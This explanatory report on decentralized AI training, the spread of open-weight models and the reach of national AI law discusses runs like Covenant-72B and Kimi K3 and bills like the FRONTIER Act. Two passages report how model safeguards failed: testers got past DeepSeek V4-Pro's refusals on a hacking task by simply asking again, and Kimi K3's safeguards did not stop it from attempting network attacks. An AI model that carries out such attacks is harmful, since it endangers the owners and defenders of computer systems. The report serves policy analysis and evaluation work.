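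The computers now exchange intermediate results, which, like gradients, are too big for home connections. A 4,096-token passage produces 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis redesigned the layers so that about 51 numbers per token carry all the information passed between stages, a hundredfold reduction. Machines holding the same stage synchronized by averaging a random 5 percent of their weights in the background every 20 steps.

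Avraham and colleagues found that, per unit of computing power contributed by participants, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster. The ratio might improve with larger models. Doubling a layer's width doubles the data it passes on but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a larger share of their time computing. The advantage shrinks if a larger model also needs more stages, because each extra stage adds another transfer over the internet.

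### Reinforcement learning with delayed updates

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute. In this phase, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts. A machine that generates them occasionally needs an updated copy of the weights, but it sends back only text, which is much smaller.

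The weights change while machines are still generating answers with the old version. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the developer accepts answers from a model that is two to five updates out of date. This requires extra computation, because the training machines have to run each answer through the current model before using it to update the weights.

INTELLECT-2, also from Prime Intellect, is the largest decentralized run of this kind that Epoch identified. More than 800 machines generated answers used to further train QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. The machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights, so scattered participants could do most of the work.

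It's less clear that the run improved the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 appeared to do worse than the model it started from. They caution that this might reflect flaws in reinforcement learning research generally, not in the decentralized procedure. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional centralized setup, so its results don't show whether the decentralized procedure was the cause.

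### What networks have trained so far

Each run below trained a model from scratch. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant come from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants, up to 14 machines (112 H100s) |
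| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone with the hardware, up to 20 at once |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Open to anyone who passed the checks, about 60 machines at once |

Size is a poor guide to how good these models are. Lidin and colleagues tested the first three on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. INTELLECT-1 got 32.7 percent. Consilience, from Nous Research's Psyche network, got 24.2 percent despite using nearly five times as much compute. Covenant-72B got 67.1 percent, slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6 percent) and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on a conventional cluster (65.5 percent).

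The Covenant result is the best evidence so far that a large model can be trained over the internet without ruining it. Covenant-72B used less compute than either of the conventional models and roughly matched them, though it trailed both on some other tests. The comparison isn't well controlled, because the three models learned from different data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 falls far short of matching current models. INTELLECT-1 provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. Epoch places INTELLECT-1's general ability near that of a conventional model trained around the same time with a similar amount of compute.

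At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the run, with an average of 17 per round. A program called a validator selected which updates to include by testing whether each one improved the model on a small sample of text. The run used a blockchain to coordinate and reward participants, who didn't need approval to join.

Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, which kept the chips busy 94.5 percent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1 was 82 percent, with a model a seventh of the size. Uploads were supposedly limited to 110 megabits a second and downloads to 500, but those speeds look too low to fit the communication into 70 seconds. At 14 bits for one number in 64, each update would be about 16 gigabits and take well over two minutes to upload, even before the participant downloaded everyone else's. Either the links were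 faster or some of the transfer happened while the chips were training.

The biggest internet run in the table had about as much computing power as the 192 H100s allocated to a single academic project on Stanford's Marlowe cluster. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round. For 20 participants, that is around 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or what 200 H100s would deliver at 40 percent of their peak. Marin's latest model, trained in one data center, took five times as much compute as the internet run.

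At that speed, 20 participants would need about five months to reach the hypothetical limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Forty could reach it in less than three months if the extra copies of the model barely harmed training. A network open to strangers could therefore already reach that limit, but not one of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular picture of people lending their graphics cards. It ran for 40 days in May and June 2026 with 330 outside machines, mostly using consumer cards. There were more than 600 joins and more than 600 departures. The network averaged about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as much as 22 H100s at 40 percent of their peak. It was this small partly because Pluralis capped outside participation at 60 machines at a time. Pluralis turned away about two-thirds of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, mostly because the run was full.

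Even so, not all the machines were home gaming computers. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, far more than a gaming computer has, and a fifth used a data-center card. Pluralis supplied 44 machines, including every one that held the first and last stages of the model. The run covered less than 40 percent of the tokens in its training schedule. The model's errors stayed close to those of a conventional comparison run, which is encouraging for the method, but the model is small by current standards, at 8.6 billion parameters.

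*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) lists five requirements for a large volunteer network: it must work over ordinary internet connections, train models too big for any one machine, let machines come and go, withstand sabotage, and use very different kinds of hardware. No system in 2024 met all five. Covenant showed that strangers can cooperate on a large model, but each participant needed a powerful server that could hold the whole model. Pluralis used smaller and more varied machines, but it relied on a gatekeeper and trained a much smaller model. Combining the two approaches at Covenant's scale or above is engineering work that remains to be done.

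### Could networks catch up with the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralized runs had been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

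4⁵ ≈ 1,000

Networks would then catch up in about five years. Epoch's own figure is five and a half, which means the middle of 2031.

The forecast is very sensitive to the growth rate. If compute grows tenfold a year, decentralized training would take ten years to catch up, and at fivefold it never would. The early growth started from a very small base. One volunteer project of that period trained a model with only 72.5 million parameters. Growth appears to have slowed since then. Compute rose eightfold from INTELLECT-1, in December 2024, to Covenant-72B, in March 2026, or about fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate the gap would not narrow.

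Epoch thinks much larger runs are technically feasible, and its main doubts about them don't concern bandwidth. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available ways to save bandwidth. Epoch estimates that more compression would allow 64 times as much compute over the same connections, and that sending updates during training would multiply that by another four. Together they would bring INTELLECT-1's method to around 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody has tested all these techniques together at that scale, so some may fail.

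It is harder to say where the chips would come from. Epoch counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and the largest data center had less than 2 percent of them. Plenty of hardware exists outside the biggest sites, but most of it belongs to companies with other uses for it, so a decentralized project could get only a fraction. Epoch uses two precedents to guess how much.

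Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Running at that rate for 100 days gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comparable to the compute used to train GPT-4. This estimate is generous because it assumes that a brief peak early in the Covid-19 pandemic could last more than three months, and that AI training could use the machines as efficiently as protein simulation did. Long puts the peak at half Epoch's figure.

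Decentralized training might grow much larger if networks paid people to contribute, as Bitcoin does. Epoch values the machines that run Bitcoin at about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data center of roughly one gigawatt. That is enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have counted as a frontier run in 2025. Long compares electricity use instead, noting that Bitcoin drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what Meta's planned purchase of 350,000 H100s would use. Long concludes that a network with the right incentives could gather far more computing power than any company.

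Money seems the better guide to how large decentralized training can get. AI chips cost much more per watt than Bitcoin machines, which can't train models, so participants would have to buy new hardware. They would also need a reason to buy it. Bitcoin pays its miners continually in a currency they can sell, but a training network can offer only a token or a share in a model that may turn out to be worthless.

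Epoch uses the two precedents as a range and thinks decentralized runs could grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold. It concludes that the current pace could last three to six years, but its own numbers imply a shorter period. At the current twentyfold a year, runs would reach the lower limit in 16 months and the higher one in under three years. Even if decentralized runs reached the higher limit, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would still be about 20 times larger at that point. This strengthens Epoch's conclusion that decentralized networks won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

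Epoch may also have overestimated the networks' starting point. It estimated that the network then training Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about a 300th of the speed of a frontier data center. The whole run would have taken six days at that speed. The settings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply a speed about a tenth as high.

A decentralized network could still break an agreement without catching up with the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute allowed under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even at the slower recent growth rate of fivefold a year, decentralized runs would reach that limit in about two years.

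### Who could switch it off?

Long calls the difficulty of stopping a network the "no-off problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of decentralized training. A company can cut the power to its data center, but a network keeps going as long as the remaining machines together hold every part of the model, so stopping it would require nearly everyone to leave at around the same time. If the model makes money for the participants, they have a reason to stay, and newcomers have a reason to replace anyone who leaves.

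Long sees one possible way to stop a decentralized training run in an emergency. If the network checks only some of the work that participants submit, outsiders could join and spend money submitting bad updates until the run fails. Better checking would block this tactic as well as ordinary sabotage, leaving few options except physically disrupting communications.

All of the runs in the table were easier to stop than this. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience accepted only approved participants. Pluralis let outsiders in through a program it controlled, and their credentials expired unless Pluralis renewed them. Covenant was more open, but its participants all exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service and relied on the validator to choose which updates to use. An order to the right organization would at least have interrupted any of these runs. But Covenant's developers released intermediate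 copies of the model, so another group could have continued the run, as with Marin.

Long, who works at Pluralis, nevertheless argues that decentralized training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. Commercial labs keep their data and methods secret, so users can't tell whether a model has a hidden flaw or a deliberate bias. In an open, shared run, anyone could examine the data, the code and every change to them. Participants would have to agree on how to modify the model, and they would have less reason to race each other if they owned it jointly. Kryś and colleagues write that shared ownership could also keep a few companies from gaining too much power, and that people might contribute private data if it never had to leave their own machines.

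The argument about scrutiny is partly right, because independent researchers can learn more from a public training recipe than from a company's description of a secret one. But if they discovered halfway through a run that the model was dangerous, they would still have to persuade the participants to stop, and some of those participants would be giving up income. People would also have to test the finished model, because the recipe doesn't show everything it can do.

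Long's plan would make some of that testing harder. It requires that nobody can take the complete model and run it independently, so that participants have something to sell. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this when each machine holds only one stage. Every so often, neighboring stages apply a random transformation and its inverse to their weights. The two cancel out, so the model gives the same answers, but a stage copied before the change no longer fits the stages running after it. In tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on accuracy. Repairing a mismatched set of stages took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch.

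A model like that could have public code and data but wouldn't be open-weight, since nobody could download it. Outside researchers could question it through the network but couldn't examine the weights or test a private copy. Pluralis-8B wasn't such a model, because the company ran machines at every stage and saved regular copies. It therefore had all the pieces, regardless of what the other participants could see.

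For a government, though, an unextractable model would have the advantage that it could not be restarted if enough participants left and nobody had saved a matching set of stages. Apertus and Covenant-72B lack this advantage because their weights are already on other people's computers.

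## Open weights and published methods after release

A government that could halt every training run on its territory still could not take back a model that people had already downloaded. Training takes weeks or months, but release takes about as long as uploading a large file. Even a perfectly enforced limit on training compute would not stop the spread of models trained below the limit or before it existed. This matters most for hobbyists and small labs, because they mostly work with models that a large company trained and gave away.

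### What publication makes permanent

A company that sells access to a closed model runs it on its own machines, so it can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a safeguard that fails, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses all of these options by publishing the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusals simply by asking again a few times.

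Ordinary software has the same problem. In late 2026 the security firm ThreatBook pulled CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for automating cyberattacks, from the code-sharing site GitHub because attackers were using it. By then users had copied it more than 1,300 times, and independent copies stayed online, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. The takedown probably kept some new users from getting the tool, but it didn't stop people who already had it.

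A published model can also become more capable after its developer tests it. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, attributes every improvement to post-training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting security flaws, and Z.ai reports that this ability grew faster than it expected. Since GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another group could in principle have attempted the same post-training. But Z.ai doesn't report the cost, and it had its own chips, data and staff, so its success isn't evidence that a hobbyist could have done it.

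### How the knowledge spreads

Fine-tuning is cheap because someone else has already paid for pretraining. Outsiders can also use methods that other developers worked out. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that has repeated three times since 2022, in which a leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then other labs work out what it did, reproduce it and close most of the gap. Open models took well over a year to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and under five months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the current era of AI agents.

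The analysts conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three cases are weak evidence for a trend, especially since the analysts chose where each era begins. But whatever the exact rate, knowledge spreads because researchers change jobs and publish papers, and competitors can study any product on sale.

Competitors can also use a released model for distillation, which means training another, usually weaker, model on its outputs. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch, and the usual formula for training compute leaves out the compute used to train the original model. A distilled model can therefore stay well below a compute limit while benefiting from a training run that exceeded it.

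Epoch AI estimates that eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores far below all of them on Epoch's capability measure. Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of GPT-5, which by Epoch's speculative estimate took eleven times as much compute.

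A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered GPT-4 but none of those eight open models. A state could have guaranteed compliance with that limit while people at home fine-tuned a model much more capable than GPT-4.

### What a holder of weights still lacks

Someone who downloads a large model also needs chips to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up

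2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Holding the model takes eighteen H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Adjusting every weight by the standard method, at 16 bytes per parameter, would take about 45 terabytes, or 560 H100s. Other fine-tuning methods avoid most of this memory use, but they still need memory for the frozen weights.

A 27-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card, but the user gives up some ability. On the index that Mozilla uses, the best open model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, high computing costs were the most commonly reported difficulty with open models, at 27 percent.

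Small models are improving as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that still holds, a hobbyist's computer can now run models roughly as capable as those only the leading companies had in late 2025.

The need for chips limits how many copies of a model a person can run at once much more than whether they can run one. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. In an experiment that Epoch published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at around $1,000 each. Ten thousand of the $46 runs would cost $460,000 a day if repeated daily, and whoever rented out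 the chips would have a chance to notice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes demand for tokens growing much faster than supply, so anyone seeking that much capacity would also have to compete with paying customers for it.

Control over large computing clusters protects against someone who wants to run thousands of AI agents, but it does little to stop someone who needs a model only once, to solve a single dangerous problem.

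### How far behind open models are

Most estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in 2026 fall between two and seven months. The estimates vary partly because they compare different things.

Epoch combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Eight points is also the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so an open developer that is four months behind might need longer than that to catch up. The scores are also imprecise, with a confidence range nearly 11 points wide for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, although some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike and matters less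 when comparing them.

Mozilla's figure of about 4.4 months comes from data on how long a task a model can handle. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months then means that closed models can handle tasks

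2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. For Claude Opus 4.6 the length is about 12 hours, so a matching open model would manage about seven. Mozilla also calculates a faster doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would draw level in under eleven months. That seems doubtful, because Mozilla itself describes a gap that opens again with each round of releases.

Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models, estimates in its autumn survey that open models trail closed ones by two to five months (Reynolds, 2026, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*). *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, traces the figure to a composite ranking called AI World. The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), varies by developer. It counts the days an open model took to reach a score that a closed model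 had already achieved. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

AISI estimated that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the attack as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it rests on a small number of simulated networks.

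AISI also warned that open developers might not quickly reproduce the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Epoch's later measurement partly supports this. In October it placed GLM-5.3, then the best open model at hacking, six to seven months behind. But hacking ability may not always spread more slowly than other skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model from four months earlier on hacking and with one from six months earlier overall.

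All of these figures measure the time since a closed model reached a given level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) cautions that this differs from the distance to the best closed model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the leader already had 60. Averages also hide weak spots. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on a test of scientific work, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent and most other open models scored below 10. Cloutier and colleagues add that developers can train for public tests. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although their own combined score may put Kimi K3 above it.

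The dates are also release dates, and companies often hold back a finished model. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before OpenAI released it. A government that learned of a model when its training ended, rather than at its release, would have considerably more warning of what open models might soon be able to do.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, during which people defending computer systems can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. If a treaty between two governments froze training at the current frontier, open developers could keep approaching that level, perhaps with less compute than the limit allowed, and might reach it within a year. The freeze would do little to keep today's best capabilities away from hobbyists unless the governments also restricted release. Open developers would probably slow down once they reached the frontier, because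 they would have no stronger model left to copy.

### The few companies upstream

The makers of large open models have more influence over what hobbyists can do than the hobbyists' own governments do, because a person at home can fine-tune a capable model only if someone has released one. Before the release, a single company usually holds all the copies, and its government knows where to find it. There may be thousands of copies afterward, so a state that wants to limit what small developers can do has its best opportunity before large developers publish their models.

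Small developers rely heavily on a few suppliers. People have built more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网. Most open models above 100 billion parameters released in the United States from January to July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻 on an earlier Hugging Face survey. The main original American models of that size came from Thinking Machines Lab, Nvidia and Arcee AI.

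The survey also found that 1.5 percent of the model pages on Hugging Face account for 99.2 percent of downloads. This is weaker evidence of concentration than it looks, because 1.5 percent of nearly three million pages is still about 44,000. Models with under a billion parameters make up 83 percent of downloads for which the size is known. Plenty of people can train models that small, so a government couldn't control the supply by dealing with a few companies. It probably wouldn't need to, because an agreement on dangerous capabilities would concern the most capable models, which have far fewer developers.

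Many of those developers are abroad. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people argued about used to come almost always from Meta, but that over the preceding year they all came from China. The United States can't order Moonshot or Z.ai to keep a model private. If it promised that no American would fine-tune a model above some level of capability, it would depend on China to keep its developers from releasing such models. China would depend on the United States in the same way for models from Nvidia or Meta. An agreement between the two would cover most of today's large suppliers, though a company in a third country could take their place.

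Upstream control also does nothing about models that are already public. It can limit what hobbyists will have next year, but they can keep and improve the models they already have.

Fully open projects are the hardest test of the argument, because they train their own models and don't need anyone else's release. Their models include Ai2's Olmicro series, released at the end of November 2026, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and Marin's latest, with 535 billion. A state can't control these projects through Alibaba or Moonshot, but it can usually reach them through whoever owns their machines. Only open networks like the one behind Covenant-72B escape both kinds of control, and that model was only about as good as a three-year-old one from Meta. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 wasn't independent of the large companies, since it started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

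The fully open labs are a small exception for now, but not for lack of compute. Apertus used slightly more compute than Epoch's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's advantage must lie largely in its model design, data and post-training, and knowledge of that kind tends to spread. If the fully open labs acquire it, they could publish strong models with complete instructions, and governments would then have to deal with them as large suppliers.

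### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 dispute

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI tested it together in the eleven days between. Their joint assessment, CAISI (2026), found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. In a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. When asked to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it gained full control in none of 41 cases, while the leading models did so in about 20.

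Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. According to the assessment, it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. No one was defending the simulated network, so it was easier to attack than a real, well-run company's network would be.

Investors and officials paid more attention to the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Kimi K3 came close to American models on general tests at a fraction of the cost. It also reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of distilling American ones.

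The industry replied on July 24 with a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The letter argues that closed models aren't inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them and because they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. It warns that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", whereas a broad community can examine open models and develop safeguards for them. It also defends distillation as a normal technique that policymakers shouldn't confuse with theft.

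Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, didn't sign. On July 27 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because the people likely to misuse them are rarely legitimate American businesses. He was concerned about open-weight models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, because nobody can withdraw them after release. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

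Both sides had money at stake. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business from cheaper competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would have that effect but denied that it was the aim. Nvidia gains when more organizations buy chips to run models themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* also reports objections to Amodei's remedies, above all that cutting off chip sales mainly helps China's chip industry grow.

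The main disagreement is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, which gives the letter's supporters at least one good example. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts this example with a critic's reply that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can. Amodei thinks the imbalance could be much worse in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, but a defense would take years.

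The value of a few months' lead may well differ by field. It helps a software company that can write and distribute a fix in that time, but it is of little use against a new pathogen. A community that discovers such a danger in a published model can't remove it from existing copies.

Mandatory testing before release would put the burden on the few companies that supply the models, and Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt startups' and universities' less capable models. The obstacle is getting every large supplier to take part, including those in China. Amodei thinks this is possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. The US government's voluntary review reportedly doesn't cover open models so far.

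Z.ai came close to such a system on its own in August, when it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Security partners vetted by the company tested the model, and Z.ai then published it under a license that lets anyone use and modify it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave defenders a little time and showed that a developer can pause before releasing the weights, the last point at which a pause works. But Z.ai alone decided how long to wait and whether the test results were good enough. Similarly, the British and American institutes could publish a warning about Kimi K3 four days before its planned release, but only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have stopped the release.

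## How far national law reaches small and ownerless projects

None of the main AI laws in the United States, the European Union or China caps the size of the model anyone may train. Where these laws mention training compute, they use it to decide which developers must publish safety plans, test their models or report accidents, and they exempt nearly everyone else. A state that joined a treaty with such a cap would therefore need new legislation even for its largest companies. To cover universities, hobbyists and networks, it would also have to withdraw exemptions that lawmakers deliberately wrote, and in places it would face limits that an ordinary law can't remove.

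### What lawmakers chose to leave out

Compute thresholds are appealing partly because they spare small developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article first published in a George Washington University law journal, points out that a very large training run costs millions of dollars, so a threshold can pick out potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers. The article treats a threshold as only a filter that should trigger a closer look, and says regulators should be able to update it.

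| Rule | Who it covers | Who or what it spares |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (adopted 2024) | General-purpose models on the EU market, with heavier duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models built solely for research; open-source models below the line, from some paperwork |
| California's SB 53 (signed 2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Everyone below 10²⁶ FLOP |
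| New York's RAISE Act (passed 2025) | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Accredited universities doing academic research |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Services offered to the public in China | Research and internal use |
| US review framework (August 2026) | Closed American models with leading hacking ability, voluntarily | Open-weight models |

Apertus, Marin's latest model and Covenant-72B all fall below every compute line in the table.

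The EU has the lowest line, and it counts compute broadly. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pretraining. This does little to catch distilled models. If a model with 23 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens for another model to learn from, that takes about

2 × (23 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.6 × 10²² FLOP

or less than half a percent of 10²⁵.

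The law reaches fine-tuning at home even less. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute that trained the original. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A hobbyist who fine-tunes it on ten million tokens uses one 500,000th of that amount. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the governor vetoed it.

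The AI Act mostly regulates the release of models rather than their training. It exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, although a company that expects to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the Commission. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this has little effect once people have downloaded the weights.

China's 2023 measures apply only to services offered to the Chinese public, so they don't cover a university or company that develops a model without offering such a service, however large the model. It's less clear whether publishing weights, as opposed to running a chatbot, counts as offering a service.

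The American exemption for open models is the most surprising of these because it came just after the dispute over Kimi K3. In early August 2026, the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework wouldn't apply to open-source or open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that an open-weight model could lose its exemption if its abilities jumped. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so its exact terms are uncertain. Companies might also disagree with the government about which hacking abilities count as the most advanced.

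Later that month the administration was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite objections from Nvidia and other companies, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). The government could enforce a ban against American businesses that host or use the models, because those businesses are easy to find, but it wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing new models from China.

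Exempting American open models while banning Chinese ones would be hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because people can strip the safeguards from either. It makes more sense as industrial policy. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Nvidia's July industry letter, also presented the issue that way. A treaty partner could fairly treat the exemption as a choice and ask the United States to reverse it.

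### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over 10²⁵

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would apply to any "entity" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definitions make no exception for universities, nonprofits or open weights. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in committee.

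Under the bill, letting other people copy or modify a model counts as deploying it. An open lab above the bill's threshold would therefore have to publish a report on its model by the time it releases the weights. It would also have 72 hours to report a serious incident, such as losing control of the model.

The bill's heavier duties are a published safety framework, a yearly outside audit and registration. They would apply only to a developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases praises the bill for concentrating on a "handful of companies". The spending test counts amounts "paid or incurred", so a lab that received its computing power as a gift, as Marin did, could conceivably train a model well above 10²⁶ FLOP and stay in the lowest tier.

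The word "entity" may cause more trouble because the bill doesn't define it. In places the bill refers to a "person or entity", which suggests that an individual might not count as an entity. A company that coordinates a training network would clearly qualify, but a pseudonymous programmer might not, and neither might seventy strangers who each do part of a training run, even if their joint model was far above the threshold. Congress could fix this by defining the term.

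The bill would also create a power close to what a state would need to enforce a training limit. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding, and fines could reach $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary couldn't use this power merely because a training run had crossed a treaty's limit, and couldn't use it at all on a model below 10²⁶ FLOP.

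That line could only move up. The bill lets the regulator raise it but not lower it, even though it also tells the regulator to consider advances in efficiency. The article on compute thresholds cites research suggesting that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. If that continued for two and a half years, the gain would be

2^(30 ÷ 9) ≈ 10

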